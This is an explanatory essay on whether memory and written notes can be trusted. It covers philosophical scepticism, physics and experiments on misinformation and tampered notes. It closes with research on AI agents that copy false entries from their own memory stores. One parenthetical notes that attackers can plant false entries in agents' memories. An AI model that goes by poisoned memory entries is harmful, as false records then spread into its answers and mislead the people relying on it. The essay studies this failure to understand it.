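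Sven Bernecker rejects the second step. He thinks a person can know something without ruling out every far-fetched alternative, just as a table can count as flat even if a microscope shows bumps. To know that Plato taught Aristotle, you need to rule out that only Socrates did, which you can do because Socrates died before Aristotle was born. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this evidence also comes from memory. It is also odd to say that someone knows who taught Aristotle but doesn't know that there was a past.

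Refuting Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago would not be enough, since it might have begun six minutes ago, or only its inhabitants might be new. Someone could also accept that there was a past and doubt only whether memories of it are usually accurate. Most of the replies work better against this milder doubt.

### Why a track record is circular

To show that memory is reliable by counting its successes, such as the times you remembered where you parked and found the car there, you have to remember those successes or read about them. Philosophers call this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source to support the belief that the same source is reliable. An argument from past successes isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because "memory is reliable" isn't one of its premises.

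William Alston made this problem prominent in the 1980s. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, he held that nobody can show any basic source of belief to be reliable without relying on it at some point. The difficulty is worse for memory than for sight. Someone could at least try to defend sight by a long argument that uses no eyesight, as Descartes did when he argued that a good God would not deceive us. Memory can't be defended in the same way, because any argument that long relies on memory to keep track of its steps.

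A very short test might avoid relying on memory. Roy Harrod suggested in 1942 that you can predict the end of a lightning flash, and see it end, within a single moment of awareness. Moon replies that one success is too little to show that memory is generally reliable, and that by the second you have to remember the first. Richard Brandt argued in 1955 that only a mostly accurate memory explains why our beliefs about the past and about science fit together so well. But nobody can survey all those beliefs at once, so Brandt needs memory to establish the fact he wants to explain.

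### Trust until there is reason to doubt

Moon questions whether anyone needs such a test. A small child can know that there are cookies in front of him without ever having wondered whether his eyesight is reliable. The demand for a test does seem fair when a man repeats a health claim from a random website while admitting he has no idea whether the site is reliable, because he doesn't seem to know that the claim is true. Moon explains both cases with a weaker requirement, which is that you can know something from a source only if you have no good reason to doubt the source. The man has a reason to doubt the website, since random websites are often wrong, but the child has no such reason to doubt his eyesight.

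On this view, the mere possibility that the world is five minutes old isn't a good reason to doubt memory. The weaker requirement removes one obstacle to knowledge, but meeting it isn't enough for knowledge. Otherwise, someone who never thought to question a horoscope could learn the future from it. A reliabilist will add that memory must in fact be reliable, which the sceptic still questions.

### Does distrust of memory undermine itself?

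The twentieth-century philosopher Don Locke noticed that someone who says memory is unreliable has to give examples of its mistakes. She has to remember those examples, so she relies on memory to argue against it.

This is awkward for the critic, but it doesn't show that memory is reliable. Hasan, in *The Reliability of Memory*, borrows an example from Richard Fumerton about a community that settles questions by asking an eight ball, a toy that gives short answers. A sceptic asks the ball whether it is reliable, and it answers "No." Its users can object that the sceptic has just relied on the ball, but they still have a problem. Locke's reply also doesn't answer Russell's hypothesis, which doesn't depend on examples of error.

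Laurence BonJour draws a more modest lesson from the fact that a person who decided to give up every belief that depends on memory would have to remember the decision to carry it out. He concludes that scepticism about memory is really a doubt about whether we are thinkers who last long enough to have a policy about particular beliefs, rather than a reason to drop those beliefs. Hasan answers that if we have no reason to think we are such thinkers, our particular beliefs are open to doubt too.

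Locke also argued that we are inquiring into memory right now, that inquiry requires some knowledge from memory, and that memory must therefore be reliable. But an inquiry takes time, so a sceptic can ask how we know, except by memory, that one is under way. Even if we have some knowledge from memory, we need a further argument to show that memory is right most of the time.

Baldwin finds a different reply in Russell's theory of the mind. Russell held that what a mental image represents depends on its causes and effects. If there had been no past, our apparent memories would have no such causes and would represent nothing. So if they mean anything, there was a past. A sceptic could deny that we know our thoughts have meaning, but then she could hardly expect anyone to understand her doubt.

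This makes it harder to state the hypothesis that there was no past at all. It helps much less with any given memory, since Baldwin accepts that each one may be mistaken. Another problem is that, on this theory, Frise's man who came into existence at noon would apparently have no beliefs about earlier events, yet Frise's story that he shares Smith's beliefs about them seems to make sense.

### Accurate memory as the best explanation

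Hasan tries to find a reason to trust memory that is available within a single moment, which Harrod couldn't do. You seem to remember hearing crickets for some time, and you hear crickets now. Of all the experiences you could be having, you are having the one you would expect if the apparent memory is correct. That would be a remarkable coincidence if memory had no connection with the past. Hasan argues that the best explanation is that you did hear crickets, that hearing them caused the memory, and that the sound has continued.

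The argument concerns only experiences, so it makes no difference if the "crickets" are actually frogs. It depends on the assumptions that patterns in experience tend to continue and that we can be justified in thinking so without evidence from the past.

Robert Coburn objected to Harrod that a false memory could pass the same test. Suppose the chirping has come in ten-minute bursts, with ten-minute gaps, for ten hours, and the latest burst began thirty seconds ago. You wrongly seem to remember several minutes of unbroken chirping. The pattern of bursts and gaps predicts the present sound at least as well as the unbroken chirping you remember. Hasan replies that this pattern doesn't explain why the sound matches what you seem to remember. A hypothesis that did explain the match would need a hidden cause of both the memory and the sound, which makes it more complicated than the hypothesis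 that your memory is accurate.

Hasan moves from one memory to memory in general by imagining that you think of a number up to a billion and Raymond names it correctly. You would suspect that he could have named other numbers too. One success can be strong evidence if it was very unlikely to happen by luck. If you had given mind-reading one chance in a million, his answer would raise the odds of mind-reading over a lucky guess to about a thousand to one. But a hidden camera would explain his answer equally well, and you couldn't tell from the number alone whether he had used one or read your mind.

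Critics doubt that anyone can hold the whole argument in mind at once. Hasan mentions research suggesting that people can attend to only about four things at a time, but he thinks related items may count as one. He admits that the argument's support for memory may be modest and that it covers only apparent memories of one's own experiences. He hopes this is enough for a person to use those memories in longer arguments for trusting other memories.

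The cricket case isn't evidence against Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, because the remembered chirping may have happened within those five minutes. Hasan's musical examples involve older memories. When you hear the opening of Beethoven's Fifth, you seem to remember how it continues, and it does continue that way. A world that began five minutes ago could contain both the recording and a matching memory, but the hypothesis doesn't explain the match unless something arranged it.

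Frise and McCain (2020) offer another explanatory argument in *Forgetting memory skepticism*. They say that a doubt about memory severe enough to leave us with no beliefs or other attitudes would defeat itself, and that a weaker doubt leaves us something to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their explanation is that we have beliefs now because memory takes in earlier ones and passes them on, and on the simplest account it changes them little. If that account is right, memory has the conditional reliability that Goldman's rule for preserved beliefs requires. But the evidence that remembering rebuilds its content makes the account less convincing.

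### Can a circular argument be harmless?

Alston thought that some circularity is unavoidable and that it needn't ruin an argument. He called a source reliable if it gives mostly true beliefs in the situations people normally meet, so a good track record in those situations is strong evidence of reliability. Suppose memory is in fact reliable, and that this is enough to justify what you remember. Then you are justified in believing that you found the car on Monday, and your keys on Tuesday, where you remembered leaving them. From many such cases you can infer that your memory is reliable, without having established this beforehand.

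But a crystal-ball gazer can argue in the same way, using the ball to confirm its own predictions. Alston answers that the gazer's premises are unjustified if the ball is unreliable. That may be true, but the gazer can't discover it from the argument. Alston recognised that such arguments don't help anyone tell which sources deserve trust.

Michael Bergmann argues that whether circularity is harmless depends on the person's doubts. If she already seriously doubts her memory, or ought to, she can't use it to reassure herself. Otherwise, she can use it to learn that it is reliable. Moon accepts something like this, but admits he is still drawn to Fumerton's complaint that "You cannot use memory to justify the reliability of memory!"

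A circular test can still be worth doing, because memory could fail it. If the engineer's recollections kept contradicting one another and her notes, she would have good reason to distrust at least some of them. When they agree, she can rule out errors that would have caused conflicts, but not errors that fit together, as they do perfectly in Russell's hypothesis.

### What this leaves open about one memory or one note

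Even a complete answer to the sceptic would not tell the engineer whether valve B sticks. If ninety of her hundred lines are right, memory and notes are reliable in general, and this line may still be one of the other ten. Moon separates doubts about all of memory from local doubts, which concern certain circumstances and certain subjects. Suppose you remember dazzling everyone at a party where you were drunk, and you know from experience that drink makes you remember yourself as wittier than you were. You don't know that you dazzled anyone, though you can still know that you were there. (Psychologists have measured how often people's memories go wrong, and in what conditions.)

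Local doubts are easier to settle because they leave other records to rely on. The engineer can check the line she wrote against a repair log, or her memory of the test against the date on a train ticket. It's harder to say how far a local doubt should extend. If she had a fever on the day of the test, she should perhaps distrust the temperature she wrote down, but it's less clear whether she should distrust the letter on the valve. Moon leaves open how to decide this in general.

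Frise argues that most people don't realise how much of an event they reconstruct when they remember it. If someone's justification for a belief about an event depends on the false assumption that memory works like a recording, then on Frise's view they may lack knowledge of the event, even if their memory is reliable and the belief is true.

### Records and the early universe

Physics seems at first to make Russell's hypothesis more than merely possible. The basic laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of a thing's particles would look the same to us. A glass of lukewarm water has far higher entropy than a glass with an ice cube in it, because many more arrangements of molecules look like lukewarm water.

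A glass of water contains a half-melted ice cube. If every arrangement of molecules that fits the glass's present appearance is equally likely, the ice will almost certainly be more melted in ten minutes. But because the laws of physics work both forward and backward in time, the same assumption implies that the ice was also almost certainly more melted ten minutes ago, and that the cube formed by chance out of lukewarm water. By the same reasoning, the engineer's line about valve B is far more likely to have formed by chance than to have been written by anyone.

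The philosopher of physics David Albert argues in *Time and Chance* (2000) that we avoid this absurd result only by assuming that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, an assumption he calls the past hypothesis. Nearly all the histories that start from such a state and lead to a half-melted cube contain a larger cube earlier.

Albert thinks that every inference from a record relies on an assumption of this kind. If you know that a billiard ball now at rest was rolling ten seconds ago on a frictionless table, you can infer that something hit it in between. You couldn't infer that from the ball's present state alone. Likewise, unless the page was blank before, the line in the notebook doesn't show that someone wrote there. The engineer may have a receipt for a new notebook, but the receipt is another record, and it is evidence only if its paper was once blank too. Albert ends this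 regress with the low-entropy beginning of the universe, which serves as the starting condition for all records.

Astronomers have evidence about the early universe, but it consists of records such as old light, so it can't support the past hypothesis without the kind of circularity Alston describes. Albert argues that we should accept the hypothesis because without it our physics gives wildly wrong answers about the past. Critics of his account include John Earman, who has argued that entropy may not even be well defined for the universe as a whole.

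The physicist Sean Carroll calls it cognitively unstable to accept the count of arrangements and conclude that all our records arose by chance, because nobody can accept this conclusion and still have good reason to believe it. Someone who draws it trusts the count because of physics, and trusts physics because of a long series of experiments that she knows about from books, data and memory. If those records arose by chance, the experiments probably never took place, and she has no reason left to believe the laws behind her conclusion.

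This argument shows that physics can't give anyone a lasting reason to think the records arose by chance, so a person who trusts physics has good reason to add the past hypothesis to it. As with the eight ball, the argument doesn't prove that the records are genuine. Russell's hypothesis remains a bare possibility because it never depended on physics. The past hypothesis also doesn't help the engineer work out who wrote her line, because a prankster's forgery would have begun with a blank page too.

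## How often do people miss errors in their memories and notes?

Even if memory is generally reliable, the engineer can be wrong about valve B, and she may not notice if a colleague alters the line she wrote. Psychologists have measured how often people miss errors like these. They compare what participants later claim with what the researchers know happened, or with an account the participants wrote soon afterwards.

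### Questions that change what witnesses remember

Psychologists call memory constructive because people partly rebuild a recollection from what they took in at the time, what they know about the world, and what they have heard since. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer tested the effect of later information in an experiment published in 1974. They showed 150 students a short film of a car crash, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. Another 50 got the same question with the word "hit", and the rest weren't asked about speed. A week later, the researchers asked all the students whether the film had shown broken glass. It hadn't, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said it had, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third group.

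Smaller differences in wording also affect people's answers. The Noba textbook chapter *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases* describes a 1975 study in which people said yes more often to "Did you see the broken headlight?" than to "Did you see a broken headlight?"

In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed 195 students a series of slides in which a red car stopped at a junction. Some students saw a stop sign there and others saw a yield sign. A later question mentioned the sign in passing, and for half of the students it named the wrong one. When the students then chose between the two slides, 75% of those asked the accurate question picked the one they had seen, but only 41% of the misled students did, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Psychologists call this drop in accuracy after misleading information the misinformation effect.

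Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza questioned in 1985 whether the false information damages the original memory. Suppose a witness sees a hammer, then reads about a screwdriver, and is later asked which of the two she saw. If she never noticed the hammer, she may choose the screwdriver because it is the only one she remembers. McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore asked people to choose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. Misled participants chose the hammer about as often as the others did, so many still had whatever memory of it they started with. A misled witness's report may still be wrong, but a better question may get the truth from her.

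### Vivid memories of shocking news

People can miss errors in their memories of shocking events too, though they may remember these better than slides of road signs. In 1977, Roger Brown and James Kulik introduced the term flashbulb memory for a vivid memory of hearing shocking news. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had one of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?* recounts that he remembered listening to a baseball game on the radio when an announcer interrupted it with the news. He never doubted this until he realised that nobody broadcasts baseball in December.

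Neisser and Nicole Harsch studied such memories in *Phantom flashbulbs*, first published in 1992. The morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they had students write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the same questions again. *Phantom flashbulbs* opens with two accounts by one student. In one, she is watching television with her roommate in her dormitory room when a news flash comes on. In the other, she is in a religion class when some people walk in and start talking about the explosion. She wrote the religion class account first, within 24 hours of the explosion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Where were you when the Challenger exploded*.

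Neisser and Harsch scored each later account from 0 to 7 for agreement with the first one. The average was about 3, and a quarter of the students scored zero. Yet the students' average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. When the researchers later showed students their original answers, in their own handwriting, none of them recovered the earlier memory.

That study had no ordinary memories for comparison, but *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* did. On 12 September 2001, 54 students at Duke University recorded how they had heard about the previous day's attacks and also described a recent everyday event. They answered again 1, 6 or 32 weeks later. Both kinds of memory became inconsistent at about the same rate. But over time the students found their everyday memories less vivid and trusted them less, while they still found their memories of the attacks vivid and believed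 them. Students who had reacted more strongly to the news later believed their memories more, but their accounts were no more consistent.

William Hirst, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of people across the United States within a week of the attacks, and again after 11, 25 and 119 months. People forgot a good deal in the first year and little after that, but they remained confident throughout. Their errors about public facts, such as where the President had been, tended to disappear over time, probably because news reports and conversations corrected them. Errors about how they had heard the news, which no news report would correct, were more likely to persist.

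These studies measure consistency, which is an imperfect proxy for accuracy. If a student's two accounts conflict, at least one is wrong, and the earlier one is more likely to be right. Even if they agree, both may contain a mistake she made on the first day.

### How people judge where a memory came from

The student who remembered her dormitory room may well have watched the news there later that day. If so, she remembered a real scene and mistook it for the moment she first heard the news. Marcia Johnson and her colleagues explain such mistakes with the source-monitoring account. On this account, people rarely store a label for where a memory came from, and instead judge its source from its qualities when they remember it. Memories of things people have seen tend to contain more colour, sound and sense of place than memories of things they imagined, which tend to contain more traces of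 the effort of thinking them up.

People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without noticing. Sometimes they reason it out, as Neisser did when he questioned his memory of a baseball broadcast in December. They go wrong when a memory from one source has the qualities typical of another. For example, a witness who pictures a screwdriver while reading about it may later remember it as clearly as if she had seen it.

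Asking people where they got a detail can reduce memory errors, but it doesn't always work. In a 1989 study by Stephen Lindsay and Johnson, participants looked at a picture of an office and then read a description that mentioned objects not in the picture. When the researchers simply asked whether each object had been in the picture, people who had read the misleading description made more mistakes. When they asked whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither, the description no longer misled people. In other experiments, Zaragoza and Sean Lane found that people claimed to have seen suggested objects even when asked about the source.

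If this account is right, people mostly infer where their memories came from. A written note can include its source, which is an advantage as long as nobody has changed the note.

### When someone alters a person's own words

In *Memory blindness* (2016), Kevin Cochran and colleagues showed participants a slideshow of a crime, then asked them either to describe its details or to pick a suspect from a line-up. The researchers later showed them altered versions of their own reports and tested their memory again. The alterations shifted their answers about the crime. Scientific American reports that the first experiment had 186 participants, and that people can miss such changes and may go on to remember the false version.

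Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, studied people who, unlike those witnesses, made a record to consult later, as the engineer did. In the first of three experiments, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a computer file. The screen then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file came back, they used it to write down the words they had heard, and rated their confidence in each one. They did this with four lists, and while they counted after the last one, a researcher added a word at the top or in the middle of the file.

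All 72 students wrote down the added word, but 19 gave it a confidence of 0%, so not all of them believed it belonged there. Those 19 may have thought their task was to copy the file. Average confidence in the added word was 79% when it was in the middle and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for words the students had heard.

The researchers then asked the students whether anything had stood out in the final list. Among those with a word added in the middle, 86% showed no knowledge of the change, compared with 56% of those with a word added at the top. Finally, the researchers said they might have added a word and asked the students which it was. Only 28% of the first group and 53% of the second chose correctly, though guessing would have been right about 5% of the time.

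So noticing nothing wrong on rereading is very weak evidence that a note is unaltered. Suppose the engineer notices 14% of alterations, as the students did when a word was added in the middle, and never suspects a genuine line. If she starts with a 5% chance that someone altered her line and then notices nothing wrong, the chance falls only to about 4.3%.

The second experiment (40 participants) and the third (120 participants) tested what people remembered once they no longer had the file. The table shows the share of words that participants said they had heard in the final list.

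| Type of word | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Heard in the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Added to the file by the researcher | 60% | 48% |
| Heard in the list before it | 40% | 35% |
| New | 2.5% | 4% |

In the second experiment, participants accepted the added word about as often as the words they had heard. Risko and colleagues conclude that reading an altered file can create a false memory. Source monitoring explains how this happens. The participants had seen the added word in their file a minute earlier, so it was bound to seem familiar, and they only had to mistake reading it for hearing it. They made a similar mistake with many words from the previous list, so the best measure of the false entry's effect may be how much more often they accepted the added word than those words. The difference was 20 points in the second experiment and 13 in the third, but neither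 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### What makes a false entry easier to notice

In the first experiment, students noticed a word at the top of the list more often than one in the middle, but the third experiment didn't clearly repeat this result. *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) reports two things that did help people notice.

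People were less likely to accept an added word after learning about earlier tampering. In an online experiment with 160 people, the researchers added one word to the fourth list and another to the fifth. They told half of the participants about the first addition before the fifth list began. In that group, the share who wrote down the added word fell from 78% on the fourth list to 41% on the fifth, compared with a fall from 65% to 58% among the others. The warned participants still wrote down about 90% of the genuine words the researchers used for comparison, so the warning did not make them reject their notes entirely.

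People were also better at catching the added word when they expected to do without their list. In another experiment with 160 people, the researchers told half of them that they would not have their list for the final test, but then gave it to them anyway. In this group, 44% wrote down the added word, compared with 66% of those who had expected the list. When asked to find the added word, 75% succeeded, compared with 54% of the others. They had probably tried harder to learn the words, and so could compare the list with what they remembered. But they may also have become suspicious when the list turned up after all.

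People who said they had relied more on their own memory were better at rejecting false entries. Part of the reason may be that they left out more of the words they were unsure of, both true and false. In the experiment about earlier tampering, participants who rejected the word added to the fourth list had written down only 80% of the genuine words on the first three lists, compared with 93% for those who accepted it.

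It's hard to say whether the engineer would do better or worse than these participants. They read their lists within minutes of typing them, while she reads her line years later, and misinformation generally has more effect after a longer delay. But an error in a line about a valve could conflict with other things she knows, whereas an extra word wouldn't stand out in a list of random words. She also has more reason to be careful, because a mistake could ruin a pipe, and the participants lost nothing by making one.

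### How writing something down weakens the check

A person can notice a false entry in their notes without outside help only if they remember something of the original. But people tend to remember less of what they expect to look up. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for relying on notes and devices in place of memory.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, ran three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied arrangements of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another, seeing only one window at a time. They could look back at the original as often as they liked, but in the first experiment half of them had to wait two seconds each time. Those who had to wait looked back less and copied less efficiently, but did better on a surprise memory test. In the second experiment, looking back weakened memory even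 when people knew about the test. In the third, the researchers made some people look back as much as possible. Those who also knew about the test overcame almost all of the loss, so people can still learn while using an external aid if they have a reason to.

The loss appears with written lists too. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, had participants type lists of 20 words and then recall them with the list in view. In the first experiment, 40 students recalled an average of almost exactly 20 words. The researchers then gave them a list of 48 words from eight categories, such as fruit, and withheld it at the test. People who had expected to have the list remembered less about both the categories and the individual words than people who knew they wouldn't have it. Megan Kelly and colleagues (2025) describe the general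 reduction in unaided memory as robust and often large.

Earlier experiments had suggested that people remember the theme of a list they offload. *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2020) used lists of words related to a single theme, which can lead people to recall related words that were not on the list. People who expected to have their list during the test recalled fewer of the real words but no fewer of the false ones. These results may differ from those for lists with eight mixed categories because a single theme is easier to remember. If the engineer remembers only the theme of her notes, she would probably notice a recipe among them but not a change from 80 °C to 60 °C.

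In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) tested what happens when a trusted reminder fails to appear. Their 320 students judged whether strings of letters were real words while watching for certain target words. When a target appeared, they had to type its partner, such as "manor" for "dune". In the first session, some students always had the pairs on the screen as reminders. Before the second session, the researchers promised some of these students that they would have reminders and the others that they had a 50% chance of getting them, then withheld the reminders from some students in each group.

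Among students who were sure they would get a reminder, those who got one responded correctly to 76% of the targets, and those who didn't responded correctly to 15%. Students who never had reminders responded correctly to 24% in one half of the study and 29% in the other. Misplaced trust thus seems to have lowered the students' accuracy by around 10 percentage points, though the groups were too small to measure the drop precisely. The researchers also interrupted the students beforehand to ask what they were thinking about. Those who were sure of their reminders reported thinking about the targets about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those without reminders.

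Even so, by these figures, a student who fully trusts her reminders does better than one who never has any, as long as the reminders turn up more than about a quarter of the time. But Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), in *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, note that people typically use reminders more than their unaided memory warrants, and that paying them to perform well reduces this tendency without removing it. A false note is also worse than a missing one, because a student without her reminder only fails to act, while an engineer with a false line in the notes may send hot water through the wrong valve.

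### Do these errors show that memory is bad?

In the misinformation experiments, researchers deliberately give people false information after an event. Outside the laboratory, most of what people hear about an event they witnessed is probably true. Michaelian therefore argues that psychologists should study a broader "information effect". If witnesses usually tell each other the truth, a memory that absorbs what others say will often become more accurate and more complete. He adds that a belief formed in this way isn't true merely by luck, since the process normally produces true beliefs.

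Katherine Puddifoot and Lisa Bortolotti argue in a 2019 paper that the mechanisms behind some false memories also help people gain knowledge. In a 1995 study, for example, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed, rest, awake". About 40% of the time, people recalled a related word, like "sleep", that had not been on the list. They had picked up the theme, which is usually the part worth remembering. Daniel Schacter and colleagues found that patients with amnesia, whose memory is worse overall, made this mistake less often than healthy people.

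Neisser's baseball game may be another such case. Charles Thompson and Thaddeus Cowan pointed out that on the day of the attack, the radio carried a football game between the New York Giants and the Brooklyn Dodgers, who shared their names with baseball teams. If Neisser heard that game, he remembered almost everything correctly except the sport.

These arguments are convincing about memory as a whole. They support the reliabilist's view that constructive memory can justify beliefs, but they are less reassuring about particular details. A process that keeps the theme and fills in the rest will be most reliable about the sort of thing that usually happens, and least reliable about exceptions, exact figures and who said what. The engineer's 60 °C is a detail of this kind. The argument from honest testimony also depends on the surroundings. It fails for a witness whose questioner keeps suggesting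 the same wrong suspect, and for anyone whose notebook a prankster can reach. (Attackers can also plant false entries in the memory stores of AI agents.)

### When confidence goes with accuracy

Confidence can still be a sign of accuracy, despite the flashbulb studies. Frise's point that ease of recall is generally a reliable basis for confidence holds for much of everyday memory. John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed research on police line-ups in 2017 and concluded that a witness who is highly confident when she first identifies a suspect is usually right, provided that the line-up is fair and the officer running it doesn't know who the suspect is. Her confidence months later in court is a much poorer guide, because by then she has gone over the memory many times and may have heard that others agree with her. In an experiment by Wells and Amy Bradfield, the witnesses all picked the wrong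 man, and telling them that they had identified the suspect made them remember being more certain when they chose.

Confidence is a useful sign of accuracy when it comes from the quality of the memory itself, but a poor one when it comes from something that would be there even if the memory were false. Repeatedly retelling a false memory can make it vivid, and strong emotion seems to have kept the Duke students confident even though their accounts changed.

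A note can also make people confident in a false memory. In the third experiment by Risko and colleagues, about three quarters of the participants said, with the file available, that they had "definitely" heard the word added to it. Much of that certainty must have come from the file, since they almost never accepted new words without it. A little doubt remained, since participants who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in the same place.

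The engineer can therefore learn little from how sure she feels about valve B while rereading her own note. If she wrote "90% sure" beside it on the day of the test, she can learn more from that figure, because she based it on what she had just seen and rereading can't have raised it.

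## What happens when an AI agent keeps reading and rewriting its own notes?

A person who trusts a false note may act on it once and go no further. An AI agent with a memory store is likely to write the mistake down again, because it records its own answers and later retrieves them as evidence. Suppose the engineer's company runs such an agent, and people keep asking it at what temperature valve B sticks. Each time, the agent goes through the same loop:

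1. It retrieves a few notes about valve B from its store.
2. It answers the question from those notes.
3. It writes the answer into the store as a new note.
4. When the question comes up again, it retrieves from the enlarged store and may get its own earlier answer back.

If an old note wrongly gives a temperature as 80 °C instead of 60 °C and the agent copies it into a new note, its memory then holds two wrong notes, and the next retrieval is more likely to include one. The agent may also count the two notes as separate evidence, even though the second is only a copy of the first.

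### Why deleting the bad note may not be enough

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish two ways a mistake can last. In the simpler one, the agent retrieves a faulty note and acts on it, which stops once somebody deletes the note. In the other, which they call error reproduction, the agent follows a faulty rule, its work log records the resulting actions, and the agent later uses that log to write a new rule containing the same mistake.

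Suppose the agent has a mistaken note that it should open valve B fully before heating the line. It follows the note on twenty jobs and logs each one. The engineer then deletes the note. A week later the agent summarises its logs into general lessons, sees that it opened the valve fully every time, and writes the rule again. To remove the mistake, she would also have had to deal with the logs and any other rules the agent had already drawn from them.

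It is much less clear how often agents repeat errors from their own notes than how this could happen. Wang and colleagues found that rules an agent wrote later were associated with rules it had written earlier, as we would expect if it were repeating its errors. But this association can't rule out that the model would have made the same mistake twice even without its logs.

### When a false note gains ground

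Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, give a mathematical model of the loop and test it on stores they built for the purpose. Their paper is a preprint that no journal has refereed. In the model, the agent never deletes anything. At each step it retrieves *k* notes at random, answers, and adds its answer as one new note. The other quantities are:

- *n*, the number of notes in the store (the paper's introduction once describes *n* as the number retrieved, but its equations and experiments use it for the size of the store);
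- *f*, the share of all the notes in the store that are false;
- φ, the share of the *k* retrieved notes that are false;
- γ(φ), the copy function, which is the probability that the agent gives a false answer when that share of the retrieved notes is false.

Retrieval is random, so φ varies from step to step. Averaging γ(φ) over all the retrievals that could occur gives γ_eff(*f*), the chance that the next note will be false. The false share then changes at an average rate of

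(γ_eff(*f*) − *f*) / *n* per step.

So the share of false notes tends to rise when the next note is more likely to be false than a note picked at random from the store. The formula divides by *n* because one more note changes the share less in a large store.

Suppose the agent has 100 notes on valve B, one of them false, and retrieves eight at random each time it writes a new one. The false note will turn up in 8% of retrievals. If the agent copies it half of those times, 4% of new notes will be false. That is more than the current 1%, so the false share grows. If the agent copies it only one time in twenty, 0.4% of new notes will be false, and the false share gradually shrinks. If the agent copies it one time in eight, the false share stays at 1%.

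The same reasoning gives a threshold for any *k*. When false notes are rare, the chance of retrieving one is about *k* × *f*. If the agent makes no mistakes when all the retrieved notes are true, the chance that the next note is false is about *k* × *f* × γ(1/*k*). This exceeds *f* when γ(1/*k*) is greater than 1/*k*, which is the threshold Chen and colleagues use. An agent that reads more notes at a time has a lower threshold because it retrieves false notes more often. It also sees more true notes beside each false one, which should make it less likely to copy the error.

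### Why runs end nearly clean or nearly all false

Once false notes are common, the outcome depends on how steeply an agent's chance of writing another false note rises with the share of retrieved notes that are false. For example, an agent might retrieve three notes and write down the answer most of them contain. If six of its ten notes are false, 80 of the 120 possible sets of three have a false majority, so the next note has a 67% chance of being false, and the false share tends to grow from 60%. If only four are false, the chance is 33%, and the false share tends to shrink from 40%. If half are false, the share could go either way, depending on the first few retrievals.

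Real models don't follow the majority so strictly, but Chen and colleagues found a similar split. Their stores began with ten notes giving a figure for an invented company, and the researchers had changed one digit in nine of them. The agent answered a plain question about the figure 150 times, retrieving eight notes each time, with no warning that any might be false. The agent itself wrote all the errors that were added later.

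Five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters made 220 runs in total. In 39 runs, at most 31% of the final notes were false, with an average of 16%. In 173 runs, more than half were false, with an average of 95%. The other eight runs fell between these groups. The false share averaged 79% across all runs, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of that figure, so the average is a poor predictor of the false share in any one store.

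Two runs by the same model show how early results can diverge. In both, seven of the first eight notes the model retrieved were false. In one run, the model still gave the true figure, did so 148 times out of 150 overall, and ended with 7% of its notes false. In the other, it copied the false figure at the first step and never wrote the true one. That run ended with 159 false notes out of 160, the maximum possible because one of the ten original notes was true and the agent never deletes notes.

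Having two competing figures in the store isn't enough to produce the split. The researchers removed the feedback from false notes by replacing the model with a coin that came up false 30% of the time whatever the notes contained. With the coin, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range that real runs mostly avoided.

The copy function also predicts fairly well how often each model's runs end mostly false. Chen and colleagues measured it on half of their invented topics and used it to simulate the loop for the other half. The simulated rates were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A function measured on only three topics was off by an average of 28 points.

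The paper does not fully explain why a run goes one way and not the other. At the starting share of 90%, four of the five models were less likely to write a false note than the store's make-up would suggest. The equation therefore predicts that their stores would get cleaner on average, yet most ended up nearly all false. Luck in the first few steps, while the store is still small, does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, starting with 80 notes instead of 10 should have cut the spread within each model by about 65%, but it cut it by only about 6%.

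A mostly accurate start wasn't safe either. For one model, the researchers tried stores in which only one of the ten original notes was false, and half of those runs still ended mostly false. Larger commercial models did no better from the usual start. The abstract reports that 85% of their runs ended mostly false, including all 20 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, although the researchers had predicted less than half. (The paper's summary figure gives 79% for these models. That is exactly the smaller models' 173 runs out of 220, so the figure may have picked up the wrong number.)

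But the truth still survives in such a store, even when a single attempt misses it. In stores that were 90% false, four models gave the right answer on 13% to 23% of single attempts. When asked each question eight times with fresh retrievals, they gave the right answer at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions.

### Real capitals and a less random search

A model can't check a note about an invented figure against what it already knows, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 facts about capital cities from Wikidata, a public database. The falsehood they planted was the name of another real capital. They first asked each model the questions with an empty store, to see how well it could answer them without notes.

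Familiarity with a fact only partly protected models from false notes. When all eight retrieved notes were false, models copied them 71% of the time for the least familiar third of the facts and 41% for the most familiar third. They copied such notes every time for invented facts, so results from the invented world overstate the risk for real facts.

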